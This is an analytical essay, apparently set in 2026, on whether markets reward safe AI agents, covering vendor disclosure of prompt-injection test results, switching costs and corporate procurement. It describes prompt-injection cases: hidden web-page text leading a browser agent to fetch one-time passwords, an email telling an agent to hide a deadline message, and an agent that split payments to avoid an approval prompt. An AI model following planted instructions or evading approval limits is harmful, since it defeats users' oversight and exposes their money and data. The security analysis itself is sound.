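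*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies and found that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. In one test, an agent always avoided a payment prompt by splitting the payment into smaller amounts, but a limit on the total stopped it every time. A daily spending limit would protect the inbox owner better than another prompt about sorting mail.

OpenAI combines both approaches for its own staff. The settings in its *Running Codex safely* turn on Auto-review so that staff see few prompts, but they also require the sandbox and let Codex contact only expected websites unless someone approves a new one. Customers also start with the sandbox on, but they can turn it off with a single command-line option unless their employer forbids it.

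## Can a buyer tell a safe agent from an unsafe one?

A buyer can see whether an agent asks before making a payment, but not how often a hidden instruction would get past its defences. A few large vendors now publish much more about those defences than they did in 2025, but their figures are hard to compare. Most of the widely used agents surveyed at the end of 2025 came with little safety information. Some of the most useful evidence comes from companies that test their rivals' products, although those companies choose what to test and publish.

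### Why unsafe agents could drive out safe ones

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to explain how hidden defects can ruin a market. The same reasoning applies to AI agents.

Suppose half of the email agents on sale are safe, half are unsafe, and buyers cannot tell which is which. A safe agent costs its vendor $16 a month per customer and is worth $20 to a buyer. An unsafe agent costs $6 and is worth only $8, because it sometimes loses the buyer money or data. If buyers could tell the difference, safe agents would sell for between $16 and $20 and unsafe ones for between $6 and $8.

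Since buyers can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, they will pay no more than the average value, $14. A vendor cannot provide a safe agent for that price, so it has to leave the market or remove the protections. Once buyers realise this, they will offer only $8. Nobody then sells a safe agent, even though buyers would have paid more than it costs to provide.

This collapse would not happen if more than two thirds of the agents were safe, because the average value would then be above $16 and the vendors of safe agents could stay in business. But an agent vendor, unlike someone selling a used car, can change its product at any time. Each vendor could save $10 per customer by removing its protections, and it would lose no sales until buyers noticed.

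In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson brought this kind of economics to computer security. He argued that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical failures, and that one cause is that sellers and buyers have different information. Anderson and Moore later wrote that many software markets have aspects of a lemons market. In a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), they added that companies racing to dominate a new platform need to attract application developers, who find security gets in their way, so these companies start with too little security and leave users to deal with much of the inconvenience of the security they do provide.

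Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objected that sellers of security know as little as buyers do. It discussed a survey in which nearly every company rated its security measures as equally effective, regardless of its spending or number of incidents. The survey shows that buyers struggle to judge security even after paying for it, but it doesn't show whether sellers know more. Anderson and Moore accepted that vendors sometimes don't know how secure their own software is, and considered this worse than a lemons market.

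Agent vendors can now learn more about how safe their products are by running thousands of automated attacks on them before release. Buyers see the results only if vendors publish them. This makes the market more like Akerlof's, in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do, but it also gives safe vendors test results to show buyers.

If vendors can cheaply prove how safe their agents are, the safest vendor has a reason to do so. The next safest then has to follow, or buyers will assume it is no better than the other vendors that haven't offered proof. Eventually only the worst vendors publish nothing. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. It holds only if buyers can check the proof and notice when a vendor hasn't published any.

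### What a free trial leaves out

During a free trial, the inbox owner can see whether the agent shows a confirmation prompt before it sends money. After a few weeks, they will know how often it puts mail in the wrong folder. But if the agent forwards last year's tax return to an attacker and deletes the email containing the attacker's instructions, the owner may never find out. If someone later uses the stolen data, the owner may blame their accountant or their bank.

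*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that stay hidden in this way. The security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 language models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent email. A marketing message contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

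Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't predict everyday risk, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Even so, the 17-fold difference matters, and someone who used both models for a month would probably not notice it.

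Buyers could not have inferred a model's resistance to attack from its capability either, because the two were only weakly related. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was highly capable but the most vulnerable. Most agents log their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Buyers therefore depend on what vendors and outside testers publish.

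### How much vendors disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as sandboxing, internal test results and third-party testing, about each of the 30 agents in their Index. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing from 66% of the entries for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants.

Vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in just one.

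Many developers publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and known risks. Only four agents had a card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card about the underlying model is less useful, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection but no safety results for its Comet browser. HubSpot had hired a company to try to break into its platform, but published neither the method nor the results. Business vendors were more likely to offer compliance certificates, which mostly cover data security rather than the agent's behaviour.

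According to the full-disclosure argument, buyers should assume the worst about an agent whose vendor publishes nothing. The products in the Index are widely used, so many buyers evidently don't assume this. Vendors of nine agents published scores for how well their products perform tasks, which suggests they expect customers to compare ability more than safety.

Disclosure by the largest developers improved during 2026, though unevenly. In the spring, the technology news site VentureBeat compared what four of them had published on prompt injection. Anthropic gave separate attack success rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave one score, which covered known attacks through connections to other services. Google gave no figure, and Meta tested its separate protective software instead of an agent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also gave only one prompt injection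 figure, a success rate of 0.33 on the public AgentDojo test.

By September OpenAI was publishing more, including a rare measurement of what a safer default achieves. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran its models on these tasks with and without the default confirmation policy, which instructs the model to ask for approval before steps such as making a purchase.

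With the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and the rate of all unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, the rate of all unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. No buyer could have discovered in a trial that the default made much less difference with the newer model. The policy consists of instructions to the model, so it protects users only when the model follows them.

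### Can buyers compare published attack rates?

Even when two vendors each publish a success rate for prompt injection, they have often measured different things. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are a good test of this because both OpenAI and Anthropic published results for them.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 included rivals' models and used 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan competition. OpenAI's September card used 1,810 attacks, some from a later round. OpenAI had also run its own tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the results. In the table, the Gray Swan columns show the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and the last column shows the average success rate.

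| Model | Gray Swan attacks, published by Anthropic | Gray Swan attacks, published by OpenAI | OpenAI's automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | Not given | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Not given | 2.94% |

Even the safety ranking of the GPT-5.6 models depends on the test. Luna did best against OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, and worst, by a wide margin, against Gray Swan's attacks. One possible reason is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so its models have been trained against similar attacks. Gray Swan's attacks came from contestants looking for anything that worked.

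The success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. In Anthropic's card, attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, the second figure would be about 38%. It is probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard. A buyer therefore can't calculate one figure from the other, and the two can be far apart. In an earlier Anthropic test of an agent controlling a desktop, reported by VentureBeat, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

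Results also depend on what the agent is doing and which safeguards are on. The next table shows the share of individual attempts that succeeded against four Anthropic models, all using extended reasoning. The first three result columns cover the models without extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Controlling a computer | Browsing | Browsing with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
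| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 was among the models most resistant to attacks in coding, but almost a third of attacks succeeded against it in a browser. None did with auto mode, which scans incoming content and separately checks the agent's actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks, but explained that this result depends on auto mode. The test covered 129 scenarios, so a perfect score is statistically compatible with a weakness in about 2% of similar scenarios.

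The last column applies to someone using Anthropic's own browser agent with auto mode on. The column before it may apply to a company that buys the model to build its own agent, since VentureBeat noted in the spring that Anthropic supplied its models to developers without the full set of safeguards. That company's customers could read about a 0% attack rate while using an agent that falls for several attacks in every hundred.

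Buyers can roughly compare Opus 5 with Astra through Sol, which appears in both sets of Gray Swan results. Opus 5 was a tenth as likely as Sol to fall for an attack within 15 attempts, and Astra was about three tenths as likely. This suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra, but only if the extra attacks in OpenAI's set were not unusually hard for Astra. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and rivals' models as publicly available, which may have included some safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

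Buyers also find it hard to follow a product over time. Anthropic has retired an older benchmark and OpenAI has dropped two of its earlier tests, in both cases because recent models were scoring close to the maximum. Replacing a test that has become too easy makes sense, but buyers can't compare scores on the new test with scores on the old one.

### What people do with better information

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better choices when they know more about AI systems. They asked 330 people to judge skin images for cancer, decide on loan applications and spot fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each correct answer.

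Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others saw an accuracy label, which was useful but imperfect because a third of the lemons had a high score. A final group of 30 people, whose ten systems included nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data and could identify the good system with certainty.

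With six lemons, a randomly chosen system had a 40% chance of being good. Six systems had a high accuracy score, and four of those were good, so following the label raised a participant's chance of choosing a good system to 67%. With nine lemons, following the label raised that chance only from 10% to 25%, and participants would usually have done better to answer for themselves.

The label made no significant difference to how often people used the AI systems, but it helped them choose better ones. Over ten rounds, it raised earnings by about 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six, or roughly one more correct answer, but there was no clear gain with nine. If buyers of agents behave similarly, disclosure would mostly move customers from worse vendors to better ones and bring few new customers into the market. Vendors would still have a competitive reason to be better than their rivals.

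People who could identify the good system still used it for only 57.7% of their decisions, and earned about 20% less than they would have by using it every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI despite the information they had. Buyers might ignore good evidence about an agent's security for similar reasons.

The experiment differs from the market for agents in two important ways. Prices were fixed and no vendors took part, so it could not show whether good vendors would leave or improve. Participants also learned after every round whether the answer was right, yet they still overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when they were common. Someone whose agent has leaked a document may get no feedback, and would depend even more on a label.

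Labels have changed behaviour in other markets, according to research that Erlei and colleagues review. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to favour restaurants with better grades. In experiments with certificates, buyers paid considerably more for quality that a credible third party had verified. Food companies, however, tended to volunteer nutrition information when it was favourable, and customers saw unfavourable information only when labels became mandatory. Some healthcare providers responded to published ratings by selecting lower-risk patients.

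An agent vendor could similarly publish only the tests it does well on, or train its model to pass them. A label for agents would also go out of date faster than a restaurant's hygiene grade, because a vendor can change the model, safeguards or default settings overnight.

What people say about security poorly predicts what they do. Many users say they read permission requests carefully, but few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. Most PC users told Microsoft they wanted a Do Not Track signal, yet Chrome has remained the most widely used browser without blocking tracking cookies.

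These people may be sincere, but comparing two agents takes much more effort than answering a survey. It could mean reading system cards of more than 200 pages and working out which numbers apply. A simple label at the point of sale would be much easier to use, and the experiment suggests that even an imperfect label can help if enough of the products are good.

### When rivals test each other's products

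In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported flaws in Perplexity's Comet. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how Brave's researchers hid instructions in a web page, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed the instructions and took actions on other sites, such as fetching a one-time password from the user's email or opening a banking site. Few users could have discovered this themselves, and Perplexity had published no safety tests of Comet.

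Brave had a commercial interest in these findings. Its assistant, Leo, could not click or type when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few months later, so publicity about the dangers of more powerful agents made Brave's limited product look better. Vardanyan also runs a company that makes browser agents, and argues for the kind of strict limits the company uses.

But Brave's motive for looking does not affect whether the attack worked. Perplexity and outside researchers could repeat it, and Vardanyan reports that security companies later confirmed the broader problem of agents acting across sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who were not selling a browser, also found that Comet read content across sites.

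Google's Project Zero reported flaws in rivals' conventional browsers through coordinated disclosure. Google might benefit if a competitor looked insecure, but the competitor could reproduce each flaw and fix it before publication. Publication also followed a fixed deadline, which made it harder for Google to time bad news for commercial advantage.

Tests by rivals are less reliable for ranking products, because testers choose what to test. A buyer who counted the flaws in Jo's sample, which came mostly from Internet Explorer, would have wrongly concluded that Chrome had far fewer. Rivals also have little reason to test an obscure agent that isn't taking their customers.

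AI companies now find flaws in each other's software without setting out to. While testing how well its Astra model could exploit known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and exploited two that were previously unknown. OpenAI said it was reporting them to V8's maintainers. The company competes with Google in browsers and AI models, but its Atlas browser uses the same engine, so it also has a direct interest in getting such flaws fixed.

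Anthropic had an interest in the scores it published for OpenAI's models, since its own model came first. The security writer Schneier (2026) shared the comparison with a wider audience in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI later published a worse score for Sol than Anthropic had, 27.0% against 20.0%. OpenAI used a different set of attacks, and a weak score for Sol, its older model, made its new one look better. Still, OpenAI's figures give no sign that Anthropic exaggerated Sol's weakness.

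Gray Swan's method of collecting attacks also limits how far one vendor can skew the results. Gray Swan designed the original competition with several AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute. Participants saw each model under a random name, which made it hard to single out a particular company's product. Gray Swan then gave each partner company the attacks on that company's own models and on openly available ones, but not those on rivals' private models.

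Only the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full data. Neither sells agents, so buyers could trust a comparison from them more easily than one from a vendor. But most of the models in that competition already have successors, so a comparison would need regular updates to stay useful to buyers.

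## How hard is it to leave an agent that proves unsafe?

Published test results put pressure on a vendor only if the customers who read them can switch to another vendor. Moving from one chatbot to another became fairly easy during 2026, and many people already use several. An agent is harder to leave because it also holds logins, standing instructions and workflows that the customer has to set up again after switching. Easier switching would not necessarily make agents safer, though, because customers can also leave a vendor whose approval prompts annoy them.

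### What the customer has to rebuild

Suppose the inbox owner discovers that the agent paid an attacker, and decides to replace it. Cancelling the subscription takes a minute, but the owner then has to tell the new agent which suppliers are genuine and how to file receipts, and give it access to the email and bank accounts. The owner should also withdraw the old agent's access to those accounts, since cancelling may not remove it.

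People who change browsers face similar costs, but browsers have had decades to reduce them.

| What holds the customer | Browser equivalent | What it takes to move |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Bookmarks and history | Import tools copy a summary or old chats, with gaps |
| Connected accounts | Saved passwords | Signing in to each account again and setting new permissions |
| Custom instructions and workflows | Extensions | Copying text is easy; automated workflows usually need rebuilding |
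| Staff training | Familiar menus and shortcuts | Staff have to learn what the new agent does and when to check it |
| Contract | None for most users, since browsers are free | Waiting for the term to end, or paying for two agents |
| Bundling with a phone, browser or office suite | Preinstallation | Finding and installing a rival while the built-in agent stays in place |

Switching agents is harder than switching browsers because agents have no common format for what they store. Browsers store much the same things, so one can import another's bookmarks and passwords in a few clicks. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a developer who uses Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents on the same project. The developer's preferences, and the fixes each agent has learned, are scattered across separate memories and instruction files. Moving them means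 translating the files or rewriting the code that manages the memory.

### Importing memory from a rival

Vendors have a reason to make it easier for a rival's customers to switch to them. In March 2026 Anthropic made a memory import tool available to free users. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) described it as a way to attract customers from ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant, which then lists everything it remembers about them, including rules such as "never do Y". The user pastes that list into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

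Google offers a similar tool for Gemini and lets users upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude. It was still promoting the tool in November (*ICYMI*, 2026). But in April 2026, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the tool did not work with company or school accounts, or anywhere in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. EU law already requires companies to transfer a person's data directly to another service on request. This has rarely happened in practice, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes such transfers. The group has also proposed a shared format for chat histories.

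An assistant's memory may not work well in a new assistant, even if all of it is copied. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small language models, Llama and Qwen. Each model stored information from 48 invented histories, then answered questions using the other's memory. When the notes were in ordinary language, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points in one direction of transfer and fell by about 13 in the other, compared with a model using its own notes. When both models had to store facts in the same fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", accuracy hardly changed.

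Most errors with notes came from facts the first model never wrote down. Rewriting the notes did not bring accuracy close enough to that of fresh notes in any of the 48 cases. Starting again from the original history did so in 34 of 48 cases for one of the two directions. Larger commercial models may take better notes, but they cannot recover a fact missing from a summary either. Someone leaving an agent therefore has good reason to export the full chat history as well as the memory.

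Importing memory also has security risks. If the inbox owner told the old agent never to pay a new account without asking, the import carries that rule over only as a note to the new model. An approval setting would stop the payment even if the model failed to follow the note. The old agent's memory might also contain an attacker's instruction, so the owner should read the list before pasting it.

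The chats may contain things the user doesn't want another company to have. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, that flags sensitive conversations so the user can leave them out. The tool runs on the user's computer, but for now the user has to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time.

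### Shared connections and a choice of models

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way to connect agents to tools. An accounting company can build one connector, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in their Index support MCP, although vendors often promote their own connectors instead.

With MCP, nobody has to write new software to connect the inbox owner's accounts to a different agent. The owner still has to sign in, decide what the new agent may read or change, and move the old agent's memory. A company that used a vendor's own connector may have to replace it as well. MCP therefore removes much of the engineering work of switching agents, but little of the work of setting up the new one safely.

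Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers. A company using one of these can replace a model that is too vulnerable to prompt injection and keep its workflows, connections and contract. Models differ widely in their resistance to attack, so this could be a large improvement for little effort. But the sandbox and the approval prompts belong to the agent, so changing the model won't fix a platform that lets incoming email trigger payments. Switching vendors may also leave a customer with the same model and the same weaknesses, because nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

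Companies that build on language models switch between them. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Four popular apps each used a mix of models, and better models won users quickly even when their makers were not known for leading models. The changes the paper describes had to do with quality, speed and price. A model that resisted attacks better could presumably gain users as quickly if developers looked for that.

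### How many people use more than one assistant

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months, and just over half had used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. However, they recruited people through technology forums and professional networks, and about 80% of the respondents used AI daily or almost daily.

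The wider public is less likely to use several AI tools. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 and found that 37% of those who searched the internet with ChatGPT used no other AI tool for searching, compared with about one in ten users of Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reported that 44% of adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude.

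Using a second assistant occasionally is also different from switching to it. According to IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics*, ChatGPT accounted for 76% of the time people in Britain spent on AI tools in January 2026. That figure is somewhat too high because it excludes the Gemini and Copilot iPhone apps and any AI inside other products, but it suggests that many people mainly use one assistant and occasionally use others.

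ChatGPT's lead among US users shrank between February and July 2026. The share who preferred it fell by 5.9 percentage points while Gemini's rose by 6.8, according to YouGov data reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. Some of this shift may come from new users choosing Gemini first. Researchers at the University of Maryland (2026) described the market as far less zero-sum than people usually assume, so a rival's growth does not show that ChatGPT's customers left.

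People often divide their work between assistants. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a diary study of ten users, one participant drafted an essay in ChatGPT and had Claude polish it. An inbox owner could similarly have a stricter agent handle payments while the old one sorts the mail. This would protect the money without moving everything to a new agent, but the vendor of the unsafe agent would keep its customer and might never learn why the owner moved payments elsewhere.

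All these figures describe chat assistants, which users can switch between by opening another browser tab. Agents need access to accounts and files before they can do much, so fewer people probably have a second one set up.

### What choice screens did for Firefox

Vendors that own a phone operating system, a browser or an office suite can offer their agent to users who weren't looking for one. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that about 37% of surveyed people who used an AI assistant built into their phone used Google Assistant, an older product that Google is about to retire. PYMNTS attributes this to its years as the default on Android.

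The EU has tried to weaken the same advantage for browsers. Since March 2024 its Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show a choice screen that asks phone users to pick from several browsers. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with 43 other countries. From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox use in the EU was about 113% higher on Apple devices than it would have been without the rule, and about 12% higher on Android.

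The gap probably depends more on who saw the screen than on what users wanted. Apple showed it to existing customers when they opened Safari, and later removed the "Not Now" button. Google mainly showed it on new phones, and usually kept Chrome on the home screen even if the user chose another browser. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimated the effect on Android users who saw the screen. If 36% of people had bought a new phone, a 12% overall increase implies a 33% increase among those buyers. If Samsung phones, about half the market, also never showed the screen, the increase among those who saw it rises to 68%.

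These numbers measure Firefox's users, not its market share, and two of the researchers work for Mozilla. Firefox also started from a low base on Apple devices. mjtsai's *Firefox Benefits From Browser Choice Screens* (2025) quotes the Apple commentator John Gruber, who objected that Firefox's share may have doubled and still be tiny, and that some people may have picked it by mistake. Mistakes alone would not easily explain an effect that kept growing for more than a year, but his point about the small share is fair. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasquez Duque, 2026) argues that regulators merely assumed that an earlier choice screen, which the EU imposed on Microsoft in 2010, had worked. It also says that people have misread research on a later Android screen as proof that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's share.

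Preinstallation therefore keeps many users on products they would not choose if asked, though probably too few to threaten the market leader by switching. A choice screen for agents might help smaller vendors in the same way. But it would not direct users to the safest agent, because names and short descriptions would not cover sandboxes or attack rates.

### Would easier switching make agents safer?

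In Jo's model, vendors invest more in security when fewer users are locked in. Tech and Social Cohesion likewise calls the freedom to leave "a safety feature", because a safety ranking is little use to someone who cannot act on it. People sometimes leave an AI company over its conduct. DTI noted in March 2026 that people were choosing services for their values rather than their performance, sometimes in immediate reaction to the news. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as one reason for leaving. A weak default setting is usually harder to understand from a headline than a deal like that.

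Customers who find safeguards annoying can leave just as easily. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, the two most common frustrations were false answers and content filtering, and users chose xAI's Grok for its content policy. Content filters limit what an assistant will say, while approval prompts interrupt what an agent does, but users notice both mainly when they get in the way. DTI also describes people giving OpenClaw access to their files and passwords because it is so useful, and calls the practice "wildly insecure".

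Users frustrated by an agent's prompts don't always have to change vendor, because many agents let them turn the prompts off. Users who want more protection often have no such option. In tests of Comet, for example, no setting stopped it from reading across sites. Safety-conscious customers may therefore have more reason to switch than impatient ones, if they know about the problem.

Customers tend to notice an unsafe default later than a strict one. An approval prompt is annoying on the first day, when the agent remembers nothing and is very easy to leave. An unsafe default may cause no visible harm for months, and by then the customer has built up memory, connections and workflows in the agent. The difficulty of switching therefore protects a careless vendor more than a strict one. Memory import and MCP reduce the obstacles that build up over time, so they should help a customer who discovers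 a theft in the sixth month more than one who gives up in the first week.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 weakly suggests that easy switching rewards looser limits. The evidence is indirect because it comes from content filters and the popularity of one powerful agent, and neither shows customers leaving over approval prompts. Better import tools could make switching reward safety instead, but only among customers who find out that their agent is unsafe.

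## Do corporate and government buyers push vendors toward safer defaults?

A large company can find out that an agent is unsafe before anything goes wrong by attacking it during a trial, and can refuse to sign until the vendor changes a setting. Corporate buyers have obtained controls that individual customers don't get, but there is little sign that they have made the default safer for everyone. Most of the checks they rely on concern how the vendor handles data and barely test how the agent behaves. The US military, a very large buyer, has even punished a vendor for keeping limits on its product.

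### What a purchase tests

Suppose an accountancy firm with 300 staff wants an agent to sort its email and pay its suppliers. Buying one would typically take six steps.

| Step | What the firm learns or gains | Does it examine the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The vendor's own answers about encryption, staff access and past breaches | Only if the firm adds questions about it |
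| SOC 2 report | Whether the vendor's controls over its systems and data are sound | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the vendor has a process for managing AI risks | Only indirectly |
| Pilot | How well the agent does the firm's own work | Yes, but usually without attackers |
| Contract | Who pays for losses, and what the vendor may do with the data | No, but it can require particular settings |
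| Administrator controls | Power to block certain tools, sites and modes for all staff | No, but they limit what a fooled agent can do |

An independent accountant writes the SOC 2 report after checking the vendor's controls against criteria for security and, if the vendor chooses, other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The accountant might confirm that only authorised engineers can open customers' email and that people who leave the company lose their access. SOC 2 doesn't require anyone to test how the agent responds to hostile emails, so a vendor could get a clean report even if its agent paid every attacker who emailed it.

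ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people, and correct problems it finds. But the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so one certified vendor could accept ten times as much risk from prompt injection as another, even if both had assessed it.

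Vendors of business agents document compliance much more often than safety. Staufer and colleagues found that these vendors define safety mainly as compliance and data security, which is consistent with 66% of the safety entries for their platforms being empty. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only five had no documented compliance standard, while 25 had no published internal safety test results. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2 and compliance with health privacy law for its Breeze agents. Tool permissions and user roles determine what those agents may do, and the customer is responsible for any further guardrails.

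The pilot is the only step in which the firm watches the agent work. If the firm sends 50 hostile test emails and the agent resists them all, the true success rate of such attacks could still be nearly 6%. To rule out a rate above 1% with the usual 95% confidence, the firm would need to try about 300 varied attacks and see the agent resist every one. If that testing cost $60,000, it would come to $200 per employee at the accountancy firm but only $1 at a bank with 60,000 staff. The vendor might then release a new model, which would make the results out of date.

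A contract can fill some of these gaps, for example by requiring the vendor to give notice before it loosens a default. Administrator controls are useful too, but vary in quality. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. On some platforms, customers could stop one agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment.

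Insurers have more reason than accountants to care how an agent behaves, because they pay for its accidents. But some have chosen to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude claims arising from generative AI in general liability policies, using standard wording drafted by the data company Verisk. An exclusion may make a customer more cautious, but it doesn't help the customer identify which agent is safer. The start-up AIUC's approach is more promising, because the audit includes attacks on the agent itself and vendors can buy insurance linked to the result.

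Around 2021, many insurers began requiring companies to use multifactor authentication before covering them against cyberattacks. This got customers to turn the feature on, but Microsoft had already made it the default for new business customers in 2019. Insurers would have more influence on agent vendors if they charged lower premiums to companies using products with safer defaults, since those vendors could then advertise the saving.

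### What JPMorgan Chase asked its suppliers for

At least one very large customer has complained publicly about relying on certificates. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025), JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, wrote that annual compliance checks were not enough and that suppliers should provide "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that their controls work. Opet also asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products and to ship secure settings by default.

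Opet blamed the problem on fierce competition, saying it had led software companies to rush out features without building in protections or turning them on by default. A customer naturally wants its suppliers to bear more of the cost of security, but the bank had also seen the consequences. Its suppliers had suffered a number of incidents over three years, and it had cut off some of them after attackers got in.

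One of Opet's examples, an AI service that organises calendars, resembles the inbox owner's agent. The service connects to a company's email with a token, a digital key that lets it in without a password. If attackers take over the service, they can read the company's confidential messages. An approval prompt would not help, because the attackers would use the token directly, without going through the agent. Limiting the service to the calendar by default would protect the email.

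The letter put limited pressure on any particular vendor. Opet named no supplier, set no deadline and did not say which products the bank would stop buying. Opet urged other customers to reject risky connections until suppliers offered something better, but also wrote that organisations have little choice except to depend on a few leading providers. If one of the world's largest banks sees itself as that dependent, most customers' threats to leave are unlikely to worry a vendor much.

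### Gartner's advice to block agentic browsers

In December 2025 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, told its clients to block agentic browsers altogether. Its analysts warned that the browsers' default settings "prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. They were worried about prompt injection, stolen passwords, expensive mistakes such as booking the wrong flight, and employees telling the browser to complete their security training for them.

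It was not obvious which browsers a company should block. Gartner's definition covered any browser with an AI sidebar and an agent that can act on websites. Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out that this seemed to include Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, as well as Comet and Atlas. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Edge a few weeks later, its assistant could not click or type, so a company could reasonably have treated Edge differently from the other two.

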